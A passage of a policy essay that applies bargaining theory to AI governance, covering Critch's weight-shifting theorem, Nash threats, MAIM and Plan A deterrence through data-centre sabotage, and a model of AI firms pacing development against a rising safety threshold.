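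A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If Alice's weight is w, giving her the whole cake scores 30w, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w). The robot therefore always gives the cake to Bob when w is below 1/3, halves it when w is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives it to Alice when w is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie, so the robot could choose between them by colour. But one of the owners would never get more than half the cake, and so would expect at most 20.

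The bet appeals to Alice and Bob only because they disagree strongly. If each were only 60 percent sure, the bet would be worth 18 to each, and both would rather split the cake in half.

### How the weights must move

Critch's theorem covers any number of observations and actions. Let P(observations | actions) be the probability that A's beliefs gave at the outset to what the system has since observed, given the actions it took. Let Q be the same probability according to B. At every step, a Pareto optimal policy must choose the action that maximises

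w × P(observations | actions) × (A's expected U) + (1 − w) × Q(observations | actions) × (B's expected V)

for some starting weight w. Each expected utility takes account of everything observed so far and assumes that the system will keep to the policy afterwards.

The system judges each nation's interests by that nation's own beliefs. It multiplies each nation's starting weight by the probability its beliefs assigned to what happened, so priority shifts toward the nation that predicted better.

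Suppose the nations start with equal weights, and the system observes something to which A gave a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2. Multiplying each weight by the matching probability gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Dividing both by their sum, which doesn't affect the system's choice, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A second observation of the same kind gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which become about 0.94 and 0.06 when divided by their sum.

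| Observations so far | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One that A expected | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Two that A expected | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Two that A expected, then one that B expected | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If the two nations had agreed on the probability of every observation, the weights would not have changed. Harsanyi's theorem therefore covers the special case in which their beliefs agree.

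The proof is short. Because the system can choose at random between policies, the Pareto optimal ones are those that maximise a weighted sum of the two nations' expected utilities, each calculated before the system starts. A single decision maker would maximise the same sum if it gave probability w to A being right about both facts and aims, and probability 1 − w to B being right about both. As evidence came in, it would update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis. The weights change in the same way, even though the evidence bears only on the facts and not on whose aims are right.

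### Why both might accept a test

To put a value on these shifts, suppose the system divides a stock of computing power between the nations. Suppose also that a nation gains the same value from doubling its share, whatever share it starts with. The best policy then gives each nation a share equal to its current weight.

The nations are considering a test of a safety method. A thinks the method has an 80 percent chance of passing, and B thinks 20 percent. With equal starting weights, A gets 80 percent of the computing power if the method passes and 20 percent if it fails, and B gets the rest. Each nation thinks it has an 80 percent chance of getting the larger share. By its own beliefs, this is as good as a guaranteed 61 percent (0.8^0.8 × 0.2^0.2 ≈ 0.61), compared with 50 percent from an even split.

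Each nation expects the test to prove it right, so the disagreement that might have blocked the test instead gives both a reason to run it. The shared system also covers the cost, so neither nation is tempted to wait for its rival to do the testing.

The same incentive can favour useless tests. In the example, both nations would accept a test that used about 17 percent of the computing power, even if the result did not affect what the system should do next. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a follow-up that restates the theorem, illustrates this with a bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The year matters to the two people only because of the bet. A treaty would need to specify tests whose results are useful for more than settling the bet.

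Betting works badly when one side is predicting a catastrophe. Suppose A puts the chance of a serious accident at 1 percent per trial and B puts it at 10 percent, and neither changes its estimate. If they start with equal weights, B's weight falls to 28 percent after ten trials without an accident and to 13 percent after twenty. An accident on the eleventh trial would instead raise B's weight from 28 to 79 percent. The added weight would compensate B if both nations recovered, but it would be worthless to B if the accident destroyed them. B's fear does affect the policy, which evaluates B's interests using B's beliefs, but the effect shrinks with every safe trial. A cautious nation might therefore insist on a veto over any test that it thinks could do irreversible harm.

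### When one nation has lost the bet

Both nations like the bet before the test, but one of them regrets it afterwards. Critch and Russell think making such bets explicit could lead to more successful contracts and treaties, if the parties are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled. A company that refuses to pay can be sued, but a nation may withdraw its staff and computers.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) looked at when this temptation arises. They programmed a machine to move around a grid on behalf of two owners. The first owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would go astray.

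In one run, every move succeeded. The machine set off towards goal 2, but each success cut the second owner's weight relative to the first's by a fifth. After eight successes, that relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value, and the machine turned towards goal 1. Desai and colleagues estimated the second owner's prospects by running 100 simulations from each position, using that owner's own beliefs. The owner still expected a good chance of success until the machine turned, and then its expectations fell sharply. It probably stayed hopeful because, by its own beliefs, a move was likely to fail soon and prove it right.

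In the other run, the first move went the wrong way. The first owner had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and could not recover. A government that claims to be certain also risks losing all its weight for good.

The owners in the experiment could not leave, so the experiment shows when a party would be tempted to defect but not whether it would. That depends on what the party could get alone. In the computing-power example, if either nation could do as well alone as it would with 30 percent of the shared stock, the nation that lost the first test would leave, because it would have only 20 percent.

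The nations could foresee this and guarantee the loser 30 percent. This would lower each nation's value for the bet only from 61 percent to 59, and make the pact much more likely to last. The reduction would be larger over a long series of tests, where the loser's share under the theorem could fall almost to nothing without a guarantee.

The guarantee has to rise with what a nation could get alone. If each could do as well alone as with half the stock, guaranteeing both that much would leave nothing to bet. Members of a partnership like the one in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* may do poorly alone if they cannot build leading systems themselves. The United States and China could each leave and resume racing, perhaps with knowledge gained from the joint project. The danger of that race is one of the few things that would keep them in such a pact.

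Nations can also make a bargain that doesn't involve betting on their disagreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes a case in which the United States and China both believe that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each nation values every tenfold increase in resources equally, the gamble is worth the same to it as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would much prefer to split the total and take about 5,000 each. This deal insures both nations against losing, whereas Critch's bet makes their shares less certain. It also doesn't require them to report their beliefs about a test or let its result decide their shares.

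The gains from this deal shrink as the likely winner becomes clearer. The surplus is what remains after giving each side just enough to make it accept. It is 98 percent of the total at even odds, 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and 9 percent when that chance is 99 percent. Forethought concludes that the two powers should agree early.

The side that pulls ahead may break this promise to share the winnings, as it may break any such promise. Under Critch's policy, the nation that wants to leave is the one whose goals are losing weight in the AI's decisions. A joint project that combined the two bargains could lose either member.

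Forethought suggests several remedies. The two sides could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single breach and each could retaliate against small ones. They could limit the deal to a fixed period and then renegotiate, although both might race to enter the next round of talks in a stronger position. They could also use AI systems to enforce the terms. Each side could bind itself with a system that enforces the deal even against its owner, but each would have to verify what the other's system does, which may be difficult. Alternatively, they could jointly build an enforcer with its own military force, but both governments would have to trust an untested machine with more power than either of them has.

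Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of remedies could work, but it considers deals between major powers the hardest to achieve of the kinds it studies. The remedies that rely on AI are the least certain, because the powers would have to make the deal before anyone had much experience with such systems.

### Whether the beliefs are honest and shared

The policy depends on each nation's beliefs, which a nation may not report honestly. NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, published anonymous reviews with the paper by Desai and colleagues. One reviewer thought the theorem removed this problem, because a party benefits from supplying a model that predicts well.

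The computing-power example shows that this is only partly true. Suppose B honestly reports a 20 percent chance that the method will pass. If A claimed to be 99 percent sure that it would pass, the bet would be worth only 36 percent of the computing power to A, so wild exaggeration would hurt A. But A does best by reporting 60 percent, although it believes 80. It would then get 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75 percent if the method passes and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8) = 33 percent if it fails. That is worth 64 percent to A, compared with 61 if A reports honestly, while the value to B falls from 61 to 55.

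If both nations misreport how sure they are, the equilibrium is for each to claim to be 67 percent sure. The bet is then worth 58 percent to each, still better than an even split. In this example, misreporting reduces the gain from the pact but need not eliminate it. Critch also warns that parties could exaggerate what they would get without a deal, or how much the system's decisions affect them, and he leaves these problems open.

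Later papers address dishonesty about preferences. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that learns what several people want by watching them choose for themselves. To mislead the robot, a person has to choose something worse. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) show that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn a large enough part of their rewards through their own actions. A government's spending might likewise reveal what it wants, but it would reveal less about what the government expects from a particular test, so honest reporting of beliefs remains a problem.

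The theorem also assumes that the nations have common knowledge of their disagreement. Each must know what the other believes, know that the other knows this, and so on, and still not change its mind. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who began with the same beliefs could not disagree in this way. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch replied that real people do not begin with the same beliefs, because they differ in genes, culture and education.

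But he also doubted that people ever have common knowledge of a disagreement, which his own theorem assumes. In his experience, longer discussion always uncovers a confusion or a difference in information. Two governments that bet on whether a system will "escape control" in a test might find afterwards that they meant different things by the phrase, and each could claim to have won.

Discussion may also remove the reason to bet. If talks narrowed the nations' estimates from 80 and 20 percent to 60 and 40, the bet would be worth 51 percent to each, hardly more than an even split. Critch's result is most useful for disagreements that remain after the nations have shared all their evidence, such as those about dangers nobody has yet observed.

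If the nations do not exchange evidence, the better informed one can exploit the other. Suppose B has secretly run the test and knows the method will fail. A does not know this, so it accepts the bet, and B takes most of the computing power. In his 2017 paper, Critch suggested that a nation might give up some weight in return for information. In 2020, he told Filan he hoped for mechanisms that would give all the institutions governing a powerful AI the same information.

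Critch also told Filan that the theorem describes what the parties must accept if they want to leave no possible gain unused, and is not a recommendation. He fears that people could agree to such a policy because their mistaken beliefs make it look good, and then suffer badly. The weight given to a nation with poor forecasts could keep falling for as long as the system runs. Critch wants fairness to limit this but has no theorem showing how. Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair deal to an efficient one that favours someone else. Critch said in 2020 that the work had attracted scattered interest but no sustained follow-up.

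The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. A policy that serves only A is Pareto optimal, but B would never agree to it. The nations have to bargain over the weights, and the result depends on what each could get, or threaten to do, if the talks failed.

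## Threats of sabotage as a way to enforce restraint

In 1950 John Nash proposed a rule for how two parties would divide the gains from an agreement, given what each would get without one. Suppose powers A and B must split 10 units of something they both value, such as computing power. Under Nash's bargaining solution, they choose the split that maximises

(A's share − a) × (B's share − b),

where a and b are their payoffs at the disagreement point. Nash showed that no other rule meets four conditions, which include wasting nothing and treating parties in identical positions alike. When the shares add up to a fixed total, the rule gives each party its disagreement payoff plus half of what agreement adds. If failure leaves both with 0, each gets 5.

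Now suppose A can commit to an action that would lower A's payoff by 1 and B's by 5 if the talks fail, such as disabling B's data centres. The disagreement payoffs become −1 and −5, so agreement adds 16 in total. Splitting this equally gives A −1 + 8 = 7 and B −5 + 8 = 3.

A gains 2 without doing anything to B's data centres. But if B refuses and A carries out the threat, A ends up with −1 and B with −5, and both would have preferred either split. In general, a threat that would harm its maker by c and its target by h moves (h − c)/2 from the target to the maker. The maker therefore gains whenever carrying out the threat would hurt the target more than the maker, even if it would hurt both badly.

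In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash made the choice of threats part of the game. Each party commits to a threat, and the two then bargain knowing that both threats will be carried out if they fail to agree. When the parties can transfer value freely, each picks the threat that maximizes its own payoff from disagreement minus the other's. Even a state that doesn't care about relative power therefore chooses its threats as if it cared only about that. Nash also pointed out that threats must be binding, because the party making one would not normally want to carry it out.

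### Investing in threats and committing first

Suppose each power can give up 1 in advance to acquire the means to carry out such a threat. If only A does so, A gets 7 − 1 = 6 and B gets 3. If both do, each would lose 6 from failure, the threats cancel out, and each gets 5 − 1 = 4.

| Preparing threats | B does not prepare | B prepares |
|---|---|---|
| A does not prepare | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| A prepares | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

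This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both powers spend resources on threats that don't change the split. The threats also make accidents more harmful. If talks have a 10 percent chance of failing through a misunderstanding, each power's expected payoff is 4.5 when neither has prepared a threat and 2.9 when both have.

A party can also bind itself to a demand. If A commits to accepting nothing less than 9, B does better to take 1 than to get nothing. B could do the same to A, so each wants to commit first. If both commit to 9 before learning of the other's commitment, no agreement is possible. This commitment race is a version of chicken that rewards moving early, so it discourages exploring. A government that takes time to study the danger, or its rival's position, may find that the rival has committed in the meantime.

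### Deterrence and extortion

A's threat over the 10 units is extortion because A uses it to get a better share than it would otherwise have had. Deterrence punishes only a breach, so a party that keeps to the agreement loses nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma of the opening section, racing alone was worth 5, joint restraint 3 and being left behind 0. Suppose B can try to sabotage A's programme if it finds A racing alone, and that success leaves A with 0. If the attempt works with probability q, A expects 5(1 − q) from racing, which is no better than the 3 from joint restraint when q is at least 40 percent. If racing alone were worth 30, perhaps because the winner could dominate everyone else, q would have to be at least 90 percent.

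Whether a threat counts as deterrence or extortion depends on what each side is entitled to do. China could describe a threat to sabotage an American superintelligence project as deterring an attempt to dominate China. The United States could answer that it was developing a technology on its own soil and that China was threatening sabotage to extract a concession. If the two countries have not agreed on these entitlements beforehand, each may believe it is resisting coercion by the other.

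### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed to endanger their survival. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the resulting policy as limiting AI development at home and threatening sabotage to make rivals do the same.

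A state that saw a rival's project as a threat could escalate in steps, starting with a warning. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the next steps as cyberattacks on the rival's data centres and, more drastically, physical strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to communicate these steps clearly in advance, let each other see into their data centres, and build them far from cities. An attack on a remote site would kill fewer people and might be less likely to start a wider war.

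The threat of sabotage under MAIM is in one way more credible than the threat of nuclear retaliation. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, retaliating does not save it, so the threat to retaliate depends on anger, pride or standing orders. Sabotage would come before the rival had won and might prevent the defeat, so a state that expects to be dominated has a reason to carry out its threat. That reason disappears if the target could respond in a way that hurt the saboteur more than being left behind would.

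The threat also depends on a clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford points out that nuclear deterrence has one, since governments know what a nuclear attack is. Progress towards superintelligence has no such line. MIRI discusses an earlier proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal assumed that states can detect and interrupt some level of AI progress in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. MAIM also needs such a level, and it must come late enough that a government would risk an attack over it but early enough that the attack would still work.

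Without a clear line, a rival can advance in steps that are each too small to fight over. Suppose B would lose 100 if A came to dominate it, and 20 if B attacked A to prevent that. If each of A's steps raises the risk of domination by 5 percentage points, it adds an expected loss of only 5, which doesn't justify an attack, but five steps add 25, which does. B could count the steps together, but if it has let four pass, A has reason to expect it to let the fifth pass too.

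MIRI argues that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja aim to stabilise threats that they think states are likely to make anyway. This reasonably answers the fear that the proposal would bring threats into a peaceful contest, but it does not answer Wildeford, because states may well threaten each other over a line that neither can locate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in carefully designed deterrence, but they also list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think such a war is most plausible when a rival cannot credibly promise not to use AGI for domination. The fear of domination that could start such a war also makes the threat in MAIM credible, so if deterrence fails, the most credible threats are the most likely to end in an attack.

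### Data centres built to be destroyed

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends a treaty backed by a similar threat. In its scenario, called Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let computing power grow but forbid AI systems from improving AI research at runaway speed. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls the plan's enforcement mechanism a version of MAIM.

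Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side deliberately makes its new data centres easy for the other to destroy, whereas under MAIM a state attacks facilities that its rival would like to protect. Kokotajlo describes two methods in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, the United States in a country such as Mongolia and China in one such as Canada, where the rival could seize them without attacking anyone's homeland. He would use both methods, since some politicians distrust technical devices and others would refuse to build abroad.

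Destroying the new data centres would punish a breach, and it is also meant to return both sides roughly to where they started. The longer the deal lasts, the more computing power the two sides accumulate, and the faster they could race if it collapsed. In Kokotajlo's example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the computing power that accumulates under Plan A to dry wood stacked inside a city to help it manage a fire. Computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about 15 days in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040.

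Suppose China needed three days to discover an American breach, four to decide what to do and two to destroy the data centres. Nine days would be fast enough if the intelligence explosion took a year, but would leave little margin for one in 2033 and be far too slow for one in 2040. The threat therefore depends heavily on fast detection. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish the activity of their research data centres in real time, because monthly inspections would leave weeks in which to cheat.

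The defector could slow all three stages. Forethought describes a state that first disables the verification equipment, then starts the explosion in secret and keeps copying its AI systems and discoveries to safe locations. Meanwhile it prepares to defend its own data centres and destroy its rival's. Forethought suggests making this harder by having no country keep a military presence near its foreign data centres.

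A third strong power would complicate the threat of sabotage. If Europe caught up and placed some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, neither country could destroy them all. The United States would have to trust China to destroy the others, but China could instead join Europe in starting an intelligence explosion.

### Whether a state would carry out the threat

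Forethought's greatest concern is that a state able to destroy its rival's data centres would choose not to. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects any attack to bring retaliation. With data centres, the same expectation would protect a state that cheats, because China would hesitate to destroy American data centres if it expected to lose its own in return.

Suppose a catastrophe, or domination by the United States, would cost China 100. Losing its own data centres would cost it C. If China thinks the American breach has a probability p of leading to one of these disasters, and destruction would remove a fraction r of that danger, it carries out the threat only when

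100 × p × r > C.

If destruction removed all the danger and the cost C were 20, China would act at any p above 20 percent. As the economy came to depend on AI, C might rise to 60, which would raise the threshold to 60 percent. If the United States had already copied its AI systems to safety, so that destruction removed only half the danger, the threshold would be 40 percent with C at 20, and with C at 60 China would not act at any probability.

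C could become very large. Forethought argues that China would have to destroy American chip factories and robots as well, or the United States would quickly rebuild. Plan A puts the factories and robots in zones that the rival can easily destroy, and by the late 2030s these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that the chipmaker Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and expects far more pressure against destroying most of the economy.

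Political will might also fade. Plan A would need the threat to stay credible for about a decade, under several American presidents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, notes that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

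Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and told 80,000 Hours that this is deliberate. If destruction cost little, governments would use the threat of it for extortion, even in disputes over tariffs. He wants them to reserve it for deterring or stopping something even worse, and to settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

He also concedes that a threat this drastic might fail. In one case he describes, a new US president favours AI, American companies believe they have found a safe path to superintelligence, and other governments are not frightened enough to stop them. He replies that the danger would by then be fairly low, since otherwise those governments would have acted, and that the world would still have gained several years. The first argument depends on C. When C is 60, a government would tolerate a danger of up to 60 percent before acting, so its failure to act would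 be no evidence that the danger was low.

The losses would also be unequal. Forethought reports that each side would keep some chips in protected storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Destroying everything else would change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power from about 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1. China would therefore fall further behind the United States by carrying out its threat. In Nash's terms, a state that loses less from a breakdown has an advantage in every other negotiation, but only if it can convince its rival that it would go through with one.

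Forethought considers letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres when they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat credible, but any false alarm would be enormously expensive. A system with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each year would have nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one over a decade.

Forethought also suggests making the threat less necessary. The two sides could stop building chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal collapsed, they would have no stockpile of computing power to race with. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers to let hardware grow because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Plentiful computing power would also let developers use safer methods that are less efficient. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall,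 but would start with software. That would let the two sides explore before making a choice that is hard to reverse, since they could add data centres later but would find it very hard to give up ones they had already built.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites both MAIM and Plan A as ways to sustain cooperation by threatening data centres. The firms in its own model threaten only to resume racing, which, like the grim trigger, is easier to believe than a threat against data centres.

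### Red lines, refusals and safer threats

Agreeing on red lines in advance would help with both deterrence and extortion, because each side would know what it must not do and could treat a threat over anything else as extortion. But it is hard to write rules for technology that does not exist yet. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company that develops a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, which might make them more capable and also defeat existing safety methods. The Chinese regulator approves it, the United States objects, and the two governments have to resolve the dispute. In the discussion under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, a commenter writing as one of the plan's authors accepts that it is "relatively structureless" and leaves such disputes to be settled case by case. A red line could cover known dangers, such as a banned type of training, but new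 methods would keep raising questions it did not answer.

A target can also refuse to reward extortion. In the opening example, A gets 5 without a threat. If A makes a threat, it gets 7 if B gives in and −1 if B refuses and A carries out the threat. If B gives in with probability q, A gains from threatening only when 7q − (1 − q) > 5, or when q is above 75 percent. B can therefore discourage the threat if its chance of refusing is more than 25 percent.

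Once A has made the threat, B gets 3 by giving in and −5 by refusing. Refusing makes sense if it prevents later threats. Suppose giving in brings the same demand every year, while one refusal ends the demands for good. B then gets 3 every year if it gives in, or −5 now and 5 every year afterwards if it refuses. Refusing is better if δ, the value B places on next year relative to this one, is at least 0.8. This requires more patience than the grim trigger did in the opening section. A government that expects the race to end soon may be too impatient to refuse, and its rival may be aware of this.

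A policy of refusing to give in to threats is a commitment, so it can conflict with a threat the other side has already committed to carrying out. It also requires both sides to agree on which threats count as extortion. If China issued a threat it considered a deterrent and the United States refused to give in to what it considered extortion, the data centres would be destroyed even though both sides were following sensible policies.

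The last remedy is to make threats less harmful when they are carried out. In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer consider parties that leave the bargaining to representatives, such as officials or AI agents, and cannot predict what those representatives will do. The parties can jointly change the representatives' instructions so that, whatever would have happened under the old instructions, the new outcome is at least as good for everyone. The improvement is safe because nobody has to estimate how likely each outcome is. This assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way.

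In the opening example, A and B could agree that their negotiators will bargain as before, but that a temporary shutdown will replace any destruction. Suppose A loses 0.5 and B loses 2 in a shutdown, instead of the 1 and 5 they would lose through destruction. A still gets 7 and B still gets 3 if the talks succeed, and both lose less if the talks fail.

The negotiators must keep treating failure as if A would lose 1 and B would lose 5. If they used the milder losses, Nash's solution would give A 5.75 and B 4.25, so A would be worse off whenever the talks succeeded and would reject the change. Governments can perhaps program AI agents to bargain this way and let each other inspect the programs. Making human negotiators ignore the real consequences would be much harder.

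Replacing the threatened damage with a milder substitute suits extortion better than deterrence. An extortionist gains nothing from the damage itself, so it loses nothing from the substitution as long as the target takes the threat just as seriously. But a state that sabotages a dangerous AI project wants the project to stop, so a temporary shutdown would be an adequate substitute only if it lasted as long as the danger.

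## Two firms that can slow down: when pacing is stable

AI companies cannot lawfully disable each other's data centres, but each can speed up or slow down in response to a rival. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released in September 2026, examines when such responses are enough to make two profit-seeking firms keep AI to a safe pace without government intervention. The two firms can change speed at any moment, whereas teams in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman choose their precautions once. In the basic version, each firm immediately sees what the other is doing.

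### The firms and the danger

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold, but then it can happen at any moment. It would permanently end both firms' profits.

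The hazard, λ (lambda), is the rate at which disaster occurs. A hazard of 0.9 means about a 9 percent chance of disaster in a tenth of a unit of time. The hazard may rise as the leading firm moves further above the threshold. It depends on that firm's position, not its speed, so a firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, a firm's profit at each moment is

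e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability).

Here α (alpha) is how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β (beta) is how much it loses from its rival's. The firms discount future profits at rate r. In the paper's main example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and r = 3.

Suppose both firms start exactly on the threshold. If both pace, advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and there is no danger. Each firm's future is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 per unit of its current profit. If both race, their profits grow at α − β = 1, but the danger reduces the value of future profits, as a higher discount rate would. With a constant hazard λ, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ) = 1/(2 + λ) per unit of current profit.

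The effective hazard extends this to hazards that grow. It is the constant hazard that would give a joint race from the threshold the same value as the actual, changing hazard does. In one of the paper's illustrations, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold. A joint race is then worth 0.345, the same as under a constant hazard of 0.9, so the effective hazard is 0.9. The effective hazard also depends on g and r, so the same technology can have a different effective hazard for more patient firms.

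### Three regions

If each firm had to choose one speed permanently, the paper's formulas would give the following values for a firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold.

| Constant hazard | Both pace | Race while rival paces | Both race | Pace while rival races | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.526 | 0.417 | 0.294 | Deadlock |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
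| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Assurance game |

The game changes at two cutoffs. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace instead of racing. Here it is 0.5. The upper one, (1 − g)α, is the profit growth a firm gives up by pacing when its rival's speed stays the same. Here it is 1. The cutoffs differ because slowing down alone doesn't reduce the harm a firm suffers from its rival's progress. A larger β therefore makes a joint slowdown more attractive but doesn't change the appeal of slowing down alone.

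The main theorem of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is about which strategies remain best from every position the firms could reach when they can react to each other. It compares racing with pacing. A firm that follows the racing strategy always races. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are both at the threshold advance with it, a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up, and a firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, given that its rival is catching up.

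When the effective hazard is below 0.5, always racing is stable and permanent pacing is not. A firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of a joint race, whatever its rival does, and below the cutoff that value exceeds 0.4. This is a deadlock. Each firm prefers the race, so no promise to pace can hold and the firms would gain nothing from an agreement. The race may still be a disaster for everyone else. At a constant hazard of 0.4, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent within one unit of time, and it approaches certainty over time because the firms never stop.

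When the level of danger is between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both stable. At 0.9, a firm gets 0.4 if both firms keep pacing. If it starts racing, its rival notices and races too, so it gets 0.345 instead of the 0.417 it would get if the rival kept pacing. Racing is also stable, because a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses profits. Two firms could therefore end up either pacing or racing at the same level of danger, as in an assurance game.

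Above 1, the pacing strategy is stable and always racing is not. A leader on the threshold gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, because the danger it avoids in the meantime outweighs the growth it loses. According to the paper's summary, only pacing survives. The theorem is narrower, since it covers only these two strategies and does not rule out every pattern that mixes them.

A moderately dangerous technology can therefore turn out worse than a very dangerous one. At a hazard of 0.4, the firms race until a disaster happens, while at 1.2 they can keep to the threshold and run no risk.

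### What it costs to slow down alone

The middle region shows most clearly what a unilateral slowdown can achieve. For example, if the effective hazard is 0.9 and the leader is exactly on the threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, the leader slows to the speed of safety, 0.5. The rival races at 1 and catches up after 0.2 units of time.

During that time the leader's profit stays level, because its own progress adds as much as its rival's takes away, and it earns 0.150 after discounting. Profit after the catch-up is discounted by a factor of e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.549. If the rival keeps racing and the leader joins in, that later profit is worth 0.549 × 0.345 = 0.189, for a total of 0.3396. Racing from the start would have been worth 0.3448, so slowing down reduces the leader's total by about 1.5 percent.

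If the rival instead paces once the two are level, the leader's future is worth 0.549 × 0.4 = 0.220 and the total is 0.370, about 7 percent more than racing. A leader that could tell at once which kind of rival it faced would therefore slow down if it thought the chance that the rival would pace too was above 17 percent. The loss from guessing wrong is small because the leader gives up growth only for a while and avoids the danger during that time.

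Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Anthropic's warning that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing. The example only partly supports this warning, because a leader that slows loses its lead but can avoid being overtaken by speeding up again when its rival draws level. It would be overtaken if it had bound itself to stay slow.

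The leader also can learn little about whether the slowdown is working from how its rival behaves during it. A follower races until it has caught up, whether it then means to pace or to keep racing. Even a follower that wants a safe outcome has good reason to hurry, because the longer the leader has to wait, the less attractive waiting becomes. A leader that took this early racing as proof of bad faith would go back to racing before it could learn whether the follower would pace after catching up.

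The effect of slowing down also depends on which firm does it. The danger comes from the more capable firm, so a leader on the threshold can remove the danger for a time by slowing down, but a follower can't. In the table, a firm that paces forever while its rival races still faces the full hazard and ends up with 0.256, the worst result in its row.

A slowdown can also come too late. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms prefer to wait for safety only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, which corresponds to a wait of about an eighth of a unit of time. If they are further above it, waiting would keep them in danger without growth for so long that both prefer to keep racing. Under the pacing strategy they then race, although they would have paced if they had started on the threshold.

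### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms then give up less growth by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Always racing would then be unstable at a constant hazard of 0.9, which had allowed both outcomes.

But safety research won't always end the race by itself. If the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, fast safety research means that capability rises above the threshold slowly, so the race stays fairly safe for a long time. In the example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 3 for each unit of capability above the threshold, racing remains stable however close g comes to 1.

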